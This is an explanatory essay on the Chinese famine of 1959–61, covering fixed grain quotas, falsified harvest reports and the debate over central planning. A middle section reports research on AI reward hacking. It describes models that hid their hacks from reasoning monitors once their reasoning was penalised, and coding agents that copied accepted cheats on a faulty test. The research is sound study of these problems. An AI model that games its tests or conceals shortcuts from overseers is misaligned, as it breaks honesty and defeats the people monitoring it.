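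The system was rigid partly because the state could not run a more responsive one. A committee of about seven men in Beijing made almost every decision on procurement, and news from an outlying farm could take weeks to reach a city. The state also had a reason to keep quotas fixed, which was that this removed much of the reward for lying. If the quota depended on what a village reported, the village would gain by hiding grain, and an ambitious official would gain by reporting grain that did not exist.

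Meng and colleagues show the danger with an example of two farming regions and a city, which have equal populations and need 100 tons of food each. Every year there is a one-in-five chance that both harvests will be 20% smaller than normal. The planners know these odds, so they expect region A to produce 240 tons on average and region B 163. They plan to divide the expected total equally, giving each place 134 tons. They therefore take 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year and send the grain to the city.

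| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Produced in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 | 420 |
| Produced in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 | 336 |
| Expected | 240 | 163 | 0 | 403 |
| Taken (−) or received (+) | −106 | −29 | +134 | 0 |
| Eaten in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 | 420 |
| Eaten in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 | 336 |
| Bad harvest shared equally | 112 | 112 | 112 | 336 |

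Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. In a bad year the country has 336 tons and needs 300, so nobody has to go hungry. Yet region A, which grows the most, is 6 tons short, while the city has 34 tons more than it needs. An equal split would give each place 112 tons.

Region A ends up with less food than region B because it loses more grain after the planners have fixed the quotas. The plan evens out the difference between good and poor land, so in a normal year the two regions eat almost the same amount. When bad weather destroys a fifth of each crop, A loses 50 tons and B loses 34. Neither quota changes, so each region's whole loss comes out of its own food. The state's share of the harvest rises from 42% to 53% in A and from 17% to 21% in B.

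The production gap is the harvest the plan expected minus the actual harvest, which is 40 tons in region A and 27 in region B. Each region eats the planned 134 tons minus its gap, however large its harvest. If the weather had ruined only B's crop, B would have had the larger gap and gone hungrier. Meng and colleagues therefore needed to show that China's productive provinces lost more grain per head than the others, and by their estimates this was clearly so in 1958 and 1959. By 1960 the pattern had almost disappeared, as had the link with deaths in the following year.

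To measure the gap between expected and actual harvests in real provinces, they assumed that planners took the harvest from two years earlier and projected it forward at its recent growth rate. For each extra kilogram per person in this gap, villages kept about 0.7 kilograms less grain per person during the famine and about 0.5 kilograms less in other years. If quotas had been completely fixed, as in the example, villages would have kept a full kilogram less. Officials therefore seem to have adjusted quotas somewhat, but less during the famine than in normal times. Errors in estimating the gap would also make the effect look smaller than it was.

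### A planner who counts everyone equally

The planners in this example have good intentions. The 2010 working paper shows that the same pattern can follow even from the best plan available to a government that values every life equally.

In the model, region i has pᵢ people. Each person there produces eᵢ of food in a normal year and eᵢ − σᵢ in a bad one, and bad years occur with probability μ. A more productive region also loses more in a bad year, so σᵢ is larger where eᵢ is larger. The government takes a fixed amount τᵢ from each person, or gives food if τᵢ is negative. People then eat cᵢ(H) = eᵢ − τᵢ in a normal year and cᵢ(L) = eᵢ − σᵢ − τᵢ in a bad one. Their chance of survival, π(c), rises with the food they eat, but each extra kilogram helps less than the one before. The government chooses the quotas to

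maximise Σ pᵢ [(1 − μ) π(cᵢ(H)) + μ π(cᵢ(L))], subject to Σ pᵢτᵢ = θ,

where θ is the grain it wants for exports and reserves. The sum is the number of people it can expect to survive.

At the best plan, moving a kilogram of food from one region to another cannot raise this total. An extra kilogram must therefore do the same expected good everywhere:

(1 − μ) π′(cᵢ(H)) + μ π′(cᵢ(L)) = the same value for every region.

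Suppose productive region A ate at least as much as region B in a bad year. A's harvest recovers by more in a normal year, so A would then eat more than B. An extra kilogram of grain would do less good in A than in B, averaged over the two kinds of year, so the government could save more lives by taking more from A. It would keep doing so until A ate less than B in bad years and more in normal ones. So under the best plan, the most productive regions have the most deaths whenever the harvest fails.

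The government in this model favours no region, knows how productive each one is and knows the odds of a bad year. Its only limitation is that it cannot change the quotas after the harvest. If it could, it would give everyone the same amount of food, and fewer people would die in bad years. So a planner can maximise expected survival across the whole population and still expose the people who grow the most food to the greatest danger. Favouritism towards cities, which many historians see in Chinese policy, would make matters worse, but the model produces this result without it.

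The model explains which regions suffer most, but not why tens of millions died. If villages had almost three times the food they needed, a government trying to keep people alive could have set quotas low enough to leave every region a safe margin. For deaths on China's scale, the state must also have wanted a great deal of grain or badly overestimated the harvest. Meng and colleagues accept this, and conclude that the rigid quotas led to famine because the government misjudged production while trying to take nearly all of the surplus.

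### Would fixed prices have been better?

A government that cannot adjust its quotas could instead fix a price and buy whatever farmers choose to sell, as China did in the early 1950s. Farmers know their own harvest, so in a bad year they would eat as usual and sell less. The cities would then bear the whole loss, which falls on the villages under fixed quotas.

Meng and colleagues compared the two policies by extending a well-known 1974 analysis by the economist Martin Weitzman. They assumed that the danger of death grows with the square of the food shortfall, so one large loss does more harm than several small ones. Under that assumption, fixed quotas cause fewer expected deaths than fixed prices if

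(rural population ÷ urban population) × (average σ)² ÷ (average of σ²) > 1.

The first part of the formula favours quotas when villagers greatly outnumber city people, because many people can then share the loss. The second part favours prices when losses vary widely between regions, because quotas leave the worst-hit regions to cope alone.

In the two-region example, the rural population is twice the urban one and the losses are 50 and 34 tons, so the formula gives about 1.9 and quotas do better. Fixed prices would leave A and B with 134 tons each every year, but in a bad year the city would get only 67, a third less than it needs. In the 19 provinces in 1959, villagers outnumbered city people by nearly four to one. By this formula, prices would have been better only if the standard deviation of losses between regions had been at least about 1.7 times the average loss. The 2010 paper leaves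 open which policy would have suited China better. It does not account for the government's wish to export and store grain, which would have made the government prefer quotas. The formula also compares only two rigid policies, and sharing out the actual harvest would have saved more lives than either.

### How many deaths the quotas explain

Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas account for 32% to 43% of the famine deaths. They first estimated how death rates changed with the production gap. They then calculated how many people would have died in each province with its actual gap and with no gap, and divided the difference by total excess deaths. The 32% estimate adjusts for the intensity of the Great Leap Forward, and the 43% estimate also adjusts for national changes from year to year. With neither adjustment, the estimate is about 43%.

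The researchers rightly call their calculation crude. If the estimates were precise, the death rate should have kept rising with the gap. Before an adjustment for city population, the estimated rate is 13.6 per 1,000 where the gap was close to zero and 16.3 where it was between 30 and 50 kilograms per person, but only 14.3 where it was above 70. When the researchers used officially reported harvests, their appendix put the share at 29% to 40%, while the main text gives 40% to 43% for the same calculation. About a third is a reasonable estimate of the share, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

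During the famine, the average gap was about 15 kilograms per person. If every province had had exactly that gap, the estimated death rate would have been close to normal. By these estimates, most of the harm came from differences in the gap between provinces.

Other researchers have measured other causes. James Kung and Shuo Chen attributed about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism, meaning that provincial leaders raised procurement to show their zeal. Kasahara and Li studied grain exports, which rose from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.1 million in 1959. Over the whole Great Leap Forward, China exported 9.6 million tons, enough to feed between 17 and 39 million people for three years, depending on the minimum a person is assumed to need. Kasahara and Li estimated the effect of exports by comparing counties that specialised in export crops, mainly rice and soybeans, with counties that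 did not. They also calculated how much lower excess deaths in 1960 would have been if one condition at a time had stayed as it was in 1957.

| Kept as it was in 1957 | Fall in excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest procured | 61% |
| Grain production | 45% |
| Rules for setting quotas | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

Kasahara and Li put the figure for exports at 12% in a 2017 draft and 15% in the published article (2020). The percentages in the table add up to 158% because the causes overlap. For example, exports were one reason the state procured more grain, and bad weather was one reason production fell. Adding the shares for quotas, radicalism and exports from different studies therefore doesn't show how much of the famine remains unexplained. The 27% for quota rules also measures something narrower than the estimate by Meng and colleagues, because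 it is the effect of returning to the 1957 rules, which were already fairly rigid, rather than of adjusting every quota to the harvest.

The distribution of the export quotas mattered as well as their total. Kasahara and Li calculated that excess deaths would have been 6% lower if the hungriest fifth of counties had been excused from supplying exports and the others had made up the difference. They also found that exports did less harm in counties near a railway or with many Communist Party members, and suggest that provincial officials could more easily confirm a shortage there. Meng and colleagues, however, found that among equally productive counties, those closer to railways and cities tended to suffer more, presumably because grain was cheaper to collect from them. Both could be true, since a railway would make it easier for officials to check on a county and also to take its grain.

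Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward* attributes 61% of the fall in the harvest to government policy. Officials moved farm workers and land out of grain production to serve industry, and took so much grain that peasants were too weak to work properly. Hungry villagers also ate the seed for the next crop. Excessive quotas in one year therefore reduced the next year's harvest, further widening the gap between actual harvests and the old figures planners still relied on. Such severe hunger seems to conflict with the claim that villages had enough food on average for heavy work, but both can be true if the grain was distributed unevenly enough.

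The government began to respond in the summer of 1960, after many of the deaths. It sent workers back to their villages, let families cook for themselves and plant their own sweet potatoes, and cut city rations. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began to import more than it exported. It still set quotas in largely the same way, but it took much less grain. Procurement fell from almost 30% of the national harvest in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, and stayed below 20% for the next two decades.

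Meng and colleagues see the lower quotas set after the famine as a sign that officials had understood the risk. Ending the Great Leap Forward would have been enough if political radicalism had been the only problem, but a government with rigid quotas also has to leave villages a reserve for bad years. They suspect that rigid quotas played a similar part in the Soviet famine of 1932–33. China has had no famine since, although production per head fell by 5% to 10% several times. It never again fell by as much as 15%, so the lower quotas have not been tested by a harvest as bad as that of 1959.

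## Why did planners not learn of the starvation in time?

Verified harvest figures were usually about two years old, so the quotas that Chinese officials collected in the autumn of 1959 were probably based on the 1957 harvest. Even if every village had reported truthfully, Beijing would not have had a confirmed figure for the poor 1959 harvest until around the end of 1960, most of a year after deaths peaked.

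Many of the figures were also false, and the state was losing the people who might have corrected them. In 1957 the Anti-Rightist Campaign, a purge of people who had criticised the Communist Party, removed many capable officials and sent them to re-education. Meng and colleagues note that this left fewer statisticians and demographers to estimate the 1959 harvest. The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices and depended on bureaus that provincial leaders controlled. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) cites the memoirs of the National Bureau's director, Xue Muqiao, who advised the heads of provincial bureaus to report whatever figures would please their leaders, but to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

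### Targets, bonuses and hidden output

Soviet planners had long faced a similar problem. They judged each factory, farm and region by a few numbers, which economists call success indicators, and gave managers bonuses or promotions for meeting their targets. In 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan measured their output in tons.

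The same year, a procurement target ruined the farms of Ryazan, a region south-east of Moscow. Its Party chief, Aleksei Larionov, promised to deliver 150,000 tons of meat, about three times the previous year's amount. To reach the target, farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, and officials took animals from households and bought meat in other regions. Larionov announced success in December and received one of the country's highest honours. Ryazan's herds were so depleted that it delivered only about 30,000 tons in 1960. Larionov died that autumn, reportedly by suicide.

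Most managers were more cautious, because this year's success usually raised next year's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman, who also wrote the 1974 analysis of quotas and prices, worked out its cost in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a manager gains a bonus b for each ton above the target and loses b for each ton below it. Every year the target moves towards actual output by a fraction λ of the difference, and the manager discounts future money at a rate r a year. One extra ton earns b now. It also raises the next target by λ tons, the one after that by λ(1 − λ) tons, and so on. After subtracting these later losses, the manager gains only

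b × r ÷ (r + λ).

If the bonus is 10 coins a ton and the target moves each year by half the gap between output and the target, an extra ton brings 10 coins this year but costs 5 next year, and the loss halves each year after that. At a discount rate of 10%, the losses are worth 8.3 coins today, so the manager gains 1.7. A manager who could easily produce more therefore has little reason to, and the planners never find out what the factory can make.

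Chinese village leaders had the same reason to hide grain. Meng and colleagues report that they often understated harvests to hold down the state's expectations, and to win support from villagers or keep the grain for themselves. The practice was common enough that newspapers in the late 1950s listed it among "ten evils". In 1955, the state had tried to weaken the ratchet by fixing each plot's expected yield and procurement for three years, so that farmers who grew more did not have to sell more. In 1958, according to Fan and colleagues, the state began to base procurement on an estimate of the coming harvest instead.

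Weitzman's formula also suggests why some officials did the opposite. An official who expects to be in a better job next year will leave the higher target to his successor, so he acts as if his discount rate were very high. At a rate of 200%, he would gain 8 of the 10 coins. If he can also get credit for grain that doesn't exist, he can gain them by exaggerating the harvest.

### The harvest claims of 1958

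Early in 1958 Mao publicly criticised senior colleagues who wanted slower industrial growth. The Party removed several cautious provincial leaders, including Pan Fusheng of Henan, and promoted enthusiasts. Officials then competed to announce record yields. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tons a hectare. By 22 September the highest claim for wheat was 64 tons a hectare, and officials in Guangdong had claimed about 450 tons for rice. China's actual average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tons a hectare.

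Fan and colleagues compared the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces reported with later corrected figures. Every province had exaggerated. Jilin, the most accurate, overstated its harvest by 13%, and Sichuan, the most populous, reported double the true amount. Shandong reported 50 million tons, about four times its real harvest of 12.3 million.

Leaders in Beijing knew that the harvest reports were exaggerated, but they corrected for far too little of the exaggeration. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture put the national harvest at 425 million tons after his corrections, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the supposed surplus, and Mao proposed planting less grain to rest the soil. The area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, so the false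 reports reduced the next harvest and also increased how much of it the state demanded.

### Peng Dehuai's warning

In July 1959 Party leaders met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticising the Great Leap Forward and the false reports of high yields. Meng and colleagues describe him as the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, although Fan and colleagues note that the letter did not mention one. Officials would not collect the autumn grain for another three months, so leaders still had time to lower the quotas. But many of them did not believe that harvests had fallen, and argued that any fall was due to lax enforcement of collective farming. Mao treated the letter as an attack on him and removed Peng from his post.

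His fate showed every provincial leader what could happen to someone who gave a warning. Officials went on reporting large harvests, and according to Fan and colleagues, none of them volunteered that a mass famine was under way. A few did report grain shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and several months later they replied that the problem was under control, although the famine had worsened.

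Beijing had few other ways to find out. The state had closed the grain markets, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage, as rice prices had in Bengal. Newspapers celebrated production records, and local officials staged what touring leaders saw on farms. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders hid the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Fan and colleagues say Mao first learned of it on 24 October 1960. He then asked even his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Early in 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful leader, spent two months in his home province, Hunan, and came back convinced that the famine was widespread.

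### What Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues inferred what the leaders believed from how they moved grain. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent to other provinces or abroad. From 1958, provincial leaders decided how much procured grain to sell back to their own villages, and could do so without telling Beijing. If only the provincial leaders knew about the famine, sales to villages should have risen where it was worst, but the grain leaving those provinces should not have fallen.

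The researchers tested this on 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. They used four measures of the famine's severity, including lost output, excess deaths and the number of survivors born in each year. The table shows their estimates for each 100 tons that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

| Year | Change in grain sent out of the province | Change in grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
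| 1954 | 28 tons less | 22 tons more |
| 1956 | 29 tons less | 26 tons more |
| 1959 | no clear change | 15 tons more |
| 1960 | no clear change | 11 tons more |
| 1961 | 12 tons less | 5 tons more |

When floods damaged crops in 1954 and 1956, the central and provincial governments both responded. Hubei, which normally supplied other provinces, received 450,000 tons of grain from outside after the 1954 flood. In 1959 and 1960, only provincial leaders responded, and they had far too little grain to end the famine. Beijing had 16.5 million tons in state granaries in 1960 and continued to export grain.

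Fan and colleagues conclude that procurement was rigid in those two years because Beijing did not know how bad the harvests were. This challenges Meng and colleagues, who emphasise the rigid system itself. The two explanations are more compatible than either side suggests. Beijing could adjust quotas after a flood on the Yangtze without waiting for verified statistics, because everyone could see the flood. When a harvest failed because workers had left to make steel, the failure was much easier to hide, and planners had only old figures and false reports to go on.

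The test has two weaknesses. The same reform that gave provincial leaders control over sales to villages also fixed the grain each province owed Beijing at its 1957 level, so shipments might have stopped responding to harvests even if Beijing had been well informed. The test also assumes that leaders who knew about the deaths would have acted. The historian Frank Dikötter rejects this in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writing that Mao received many reports of the horror and pressed for more grain anyway. He quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians, including Anthony Garnaut, read this remark as a metaphor for cancelling half of the planned industrial projects.

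The evidence that planners were ignorant is strongest for the size of the harvest, because not knowing it explains why China planted less grain in 1959. The evidence that they did not know about the starvation is weaker, since some reports of shortages reached Beijing. After the Lushan conference, Mao was also partly responsible for the leadership's ignorance.

### Measuring harvests without officials

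Satellites can now show how much land farmers have planted and how green the crops are, and sensors can weigh the grain in a silo. These measurements arrive in days and would have exposed a claim of 450 tons a hectare. They do not show who eats, so even an accurate national total could have hidden starving villages.

Satellite estimates of harvests may also contain officials' errors. To convert images of fields into tons, analysts usually fit a statistical model to harvests that people measured on the ground. If officials had doubled every figure used to fit the model, its estimates would also be about twice the real harvest.

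An AI allocator that relies on reports from other AI systems could also receive false ones. Developers often train a model by scoring its work automatically, and some models learn to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. This is called reward hacking, and it is the closest machine equivalent of the heavy chandelier.

### Penalising what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but features of the solutions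 that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall, although this compares only two small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

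As in China after Lushan, reports of a problem were penalised and became rarer while the problem remained, but the causes differ. A provincial official who knew the true harvest lied because he feared for his career. Training makes penalised outputs less likely, and can do so without the model having any fear or intention to deceive. Google's researchers could also check the reasoning against the solutions and compare runs with and without the penalty, whereas Beijing had no independent record of the harvest.

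Leaving a model's reasoning unpenalised may not be enough to prevent concealment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which models learned to conceal reward hacking even though training penalised only their final actions. The concealed hacking carried over to new tasks.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

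Vaid's own study of groups covers 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents wrote code that had to pass several tests. One test was faulty, so correct code failed it. Agents could report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each agent's code submissions and whether they were accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

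Cheating also spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on Vaid's instructions. Over four rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30%. The cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was only 12%. Warnings worked much less well once a cheat was recorded as "accepted". In one experiment, 82% of agents who saw such a cheat cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

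The "sputnik" contest of 1958 followed a similar course. Each record claim that Beijing accepted showed other officials what they could get away with and made honest reports look like failure. Vaid also found a small sign of this second effect. When agents saw only honest work, in which six teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none did when they saw no earlier results.

But the agents had no careers to protect, and nobody punished them for reporting the fault. Vaid suggests that they took acceptance as permission or copied code that worked. Officials could write down a larger number without an example to follow. Models also differ, which gives grounds for hope. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments used only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they do not show how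 often cheating would start among agents that report on food stocks. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### AI and autocrats

An AI system that reports its data accurately can still mislead a ruler if people have reason to falsify the data. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could leave autocrats even worse informed. People who fear the state hide what they think and do, so the data are already distorted when they reach the model. The model repeats the distortion, but its answers look objective, so the ruler trusts them more than he would trust a nervous official. His decisions then produce new data that seem to confirm the old. They were replying to the common view that AI favours dictatorships because it lets a central authority process far more information than before.

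The best evidence that an autocracy can get more accurate information about its own cities without a free press or elections comes from China's air pollution monitoring. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared pollution readings just before and just after the government replaced local officials' reports with automatic monitors in each city. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, jumped by 35% and stayed higher. The air had not suddenly become dirtier, so officials had been understating the pollution.

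Officials soon found ways around the monitors. In 2016 some in Xi'an blocked the air intakes with cotton to lower the readings, and a court later convicted them. Even so, the pollution study provides better evidence for its finding than Farrell, Newman and Wallace do for the opposite effect, because it measures a real change in what the state knew. But the central government in that study wanted the truth from its subordinates, and the opposing argument is strongest where a ruler does not want the truth. Automatic measurements could have exposed Shandong's harvest claim in 1958, but they would have helped less at Lushan, where Peng had already told Mao that the reports were false.

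## Would more computing power have made the plans work?

China's planners set grain quotas from old and often false figures. Economists had been arguing since 1920 about whether a state could plan an economy well even with good ones. Their dispute, the socialist calculation debate, contains several separate claims about why central planning must fail:

- without market prices, planners have no common unit for comparing the costs of different plans;
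- the calculation is too large for anyone to complete;
- planners cannot gather everything that farmers, managers and consumers know;
- people will not report what they know truthfully;
- some of the knowledge does not exist until people trade.

A faster computer helps directly only with the size of the calculation.

### Comparing plans without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that a socialist state could decide what it wanted. Its planners would know that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and they could choose between 1,000 of wine and 500 of oil. Their difficulty would be finding the cheapest way to produce either.

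His main example is a new railway. It will make some transport cheaper, but building it takes labour, iron, coal and machines. A private company can compare the savings and the costs in money. A state that owns all the iron and coal never buys or sells them, so they have no market price, and its planners can only compare a list of the resources the railway would save with a list of those it would use. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, add that platinum might make better rails than steel, and that prices keep people from using it. A planner could avoid that mistake by noticing how little platinum there is. It is much harder to decide whether a farm should get more fertiliser or another tractor.

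Mises accepted that a household can manage without calculating in money because one person can oversee everything it does, and that an economy in which nothing ever changed could too, in theory. He also granted that planners may know exactly which goods people need most urgently, and that they might value a machine by working out what people would lose without it. But he denied that they could express such values in a single unit, as a market does with money.

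### Lange's trial and error

In 1936 and 1937 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would start with any set of prices, raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. Eventually supply would match demand, as in a market.

In the rice district described earlier, the 200 households have 400,000 coins to spend on rice after the building boom. At 20 coins a kilogram they try to buy 20,000 kilograms, but there are only 10,000. The board raises the price to 30 coins, and they still want about 13,300. At 40 coins they want 10,000, so the board stops. It has solved its problem correctly, but it has arrived at the market price, so the labourers go hungry just as they did under the market.

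Three decades later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that it had become much simpler to answer critics who said nobody could solve thousands of simultaneous equations in practice. His new answer was "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve them in less than a second. He described the market as a slow computing device whose adjustments overshoot and whose price changes enrich some groups and impoverish others. He still thought some economic problems were too complex for any computer, and that the market could handle larger problems than computers could.

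### Kantorovich's linear programming

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had by then found a way to value resources without a market. A plywood trust had asked him how to divide work among its machines, and in 1939 he published the method now known as linear programming. It finds the largest possible total when both the total and the limits on it are weighted sums.

Suppose a farm has 100 hectares of land and 11,000 days of labour, and wants to produce as much food as it can. A hectare of wheat takes 50 days of work and yields 2 tons. A hectare of potatoes takes 200 days and yields as much food as 5 tons of wheat. If w and p are the hectares of wheat and potatoes, the farm must

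maximise 2w + 5p, subject to w + p ≤ 100 and 50w + 200p ≤ 11,000, with neither w nor p below zero.

Planting only wheat produces 200 tons. Planting only potatoes produces 275 tons, because the labour runs out after 55 hectares. The best plan is 60 hectares of wheat and 40 of potatoes, which uses all the land and labour and produces 320 tons.

The same calculation gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much the total would fall if the farm had one unit less of it. More generally, a shadow price is the loss from tightening any constraint by one unit. Here the shadow price of a hectare is 1 ton of food, and that of a day's labour is 20 kilograms. The farm can use these figures to decide whether to drain a marsh, which would add 10 hectares but take 600 days of labour away from the crops. The extra land would add 10 tons of food and the lost labour would subtract 12, so the farm should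 not drain the marsh. Solving the whole problem again with the marsh drained confirms this, because the best possible total falls to 318 tons.

Mises's railway poses the same problem as the marsh on a larger scale. Kantorovich's shadow prices are the values that Mises thought planners might find, all expressed in a single unit. Mises's younger colleague Hayek agreed in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that even a single mind with all the data would have to give each scarce resource a numerical value of this kind. So planners can in principle compare costs without a market, if they have the data and know what they want to maximise.

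The second condition is hard to meet. The farm can measure its output in tons of food alone because it produces nothing else. A country also needs coal, clothes and railways, so somebody has to decide how many tons of food a coat is worth before the computer can start. Lange wanted shoppers to decide much of this through their purchases. He thought shadow prices were most useful for long-term investment, because market prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes.

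### How large a plan a computer can handle

A national plan must also allow for the goods that production uses up. If a tenth of every crop goes for seed, a farm that wants 90 tons to eat must grow x tons, where x = 0.1x + 90, so it must grow 100. The economist Wassily Leontief extended this to a whole economy with the equation

x = Ax + d,

where x lists the output of every good, d lists what final users want, and the table A shows how much of each good it takes to make a unit of every other.

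Computers solve such equations easily. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) solved them for 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) found it "trivial" to plan for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware.

A full plan would be far larger, because grain in one county in May is a different item from grain in another county in June. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) assumes at least 10 billion variables. With the fastest known method for linear programmes, the work grows roughly with the number of variables to the power 2.37, so a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about six days. With an older method, where the power is 3.5, the same machine would need about 3 billion years, so better mathematics has mattered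 as much as better hardware. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, handled about 12 million items a year, which would take the machine less than a tenth of a second with the newer method. These figures ignore practical demands such as moving data, but they show that size alone no longer rules out a very detailed plan.

Real economies are also harder to optimise than linear programmes, because half a railway is useless and a factory costs a lot to build before it makes anything. No known method quickly finds the best answer to every problem with such all-or-nothing choices, though a planner does not need the best answer to prevent famine. Ova argues that this difficulty rules out a perfect plan but points out that markets do not find the best answer either.

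Uncertainty makes a plan even larger. Suppose 30 provinces can each have a good or bad harvest. A plan made in advance for every combination would have to cover more than a billion cases. But if planners can wait for the harvest and then recalculate, they need to solve only the case that occurred.

### Knowledge that planners do not have

Hayek thought economists had concentrated on the wrong problem. If planners had all the data, he wrote, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic", but nobody has all the data. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge is useful only for a short time, and it disappears when officials combine different items into one statistic. Hayek also warned that totals change much less than the details behind them, partly because people constantly adjust,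 for example by finding another supplier when the usual one fails to deliver.

Hayek argued that prices let people use knowledge they do not have themselves. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing about the mine. This describes well how news of a shortage can spread without a central office. When the price of rice rises, however, using less means eating less, and the poorest people have to cut back most, as labourers did in Bengal.

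Ova considers truthful reporting a harder problem than computation. If planners hand out goods according to what people say they need, and people can make claims without giving anything up, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. If people must give something up to make a claim, planners have in effect brought back a price. Ova concludes that no amount of hardware can solve this. That conclusion is too strong for food, because planners can check basic needs without relying on what people say. They can count a village's residents, weigh its grain and measure its children's arms. These checks are expensive and officials can corrupt them, but they do not require a market.

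Other critics argue that markets also create knowledge. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) argues that faster computation cannot replace the process by which competing firms discover what to make and how. *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) argues that abolishing the market also removes the entrepreneurs who drive this process, and that no AI could replace them. Ova points out that an AI planner would learn what people want from records of what they bought, so a state that abolished buying would stop producing the records the planner needs.

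Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that technical advances affect whether planning is feasible, and that these critics treat an open question as settled. The discovery argument is strong for new products and new ways of making them, since no database shows the demand for something nobody has yet invented, but it is weak for staple foods, because planners know people need them even without a market.

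### Planning in physical units

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, a computer scientist and an economist, made the best-known modern case for planning in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They proposed planning output in physical units such as tons, using Leontief's equations, and measuring costs in hours of labour. Shoppers would still choose among consumer goods, and planners would increase production of any good that sold for more than its labour cost.

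Mises attacked labour accounting in 1920. Suppose one product takes 8 hours of work and two units of a raw material, while another takes 9 hours and one unit. If each unit of the material takes an hour to extract, both products count as 10 hours of labour. But if the material is scarce, making the first product leaves less of it for other uses, and the labour accounts don't show this. Kantorovich's method avoids the error because it gives a scarce material its own shadow price. Modern planners therefore have a good answer to this objection, as long as they don't value products by labour time alone.

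Samothrakis proposes a more modest system that would provide necessities directly and leave the rest to the market. Each day, factories would report what they needed for different levels of output, for example how much milk a dairy uses to make one, two or three pounds of cheese. Citizens would report what they expected to need. Every night a computer would draw up a new plan, so an error in the forecast would last only until the next set of figures arrived.

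He scores a plan partly by its worst result. For every good and every group of citizens, the program divides the amount the group gets by the planned amount, and this part of the score is the smallest of these fractions. If everyone gets all the planned bread but pensioners get only 60% of their planned fuel, it is 0.6. A planner cannot raise it by giving extra to people who already have enough. But if the planned amount of food for a village is too small, the villagers can starve even if they get all of it.

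Samothrakis calls the objection about missing knowledge "still very valid", but thinks it matters less for food, shelter and electricity, which nearly everyone wants and whose use changes slowly. This is convincing for how much food people need. But his model also assumes that everyone has an interest in cooperating, which was not true of Chinese officials who could win promotion by reporting grain that did not exist. Daily reports from these officials would only have misled Beijing more often.

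Chile built something close to such a system in the early 1970s. Under Project Cybersyn, factories sent frequent production figures to a central office, where a computer picked out unusual changes. The military dismantled the system after the 1973 coup, before it had run long enough to show whether a national plan could work this way.

### Moving local knowledge to the centre

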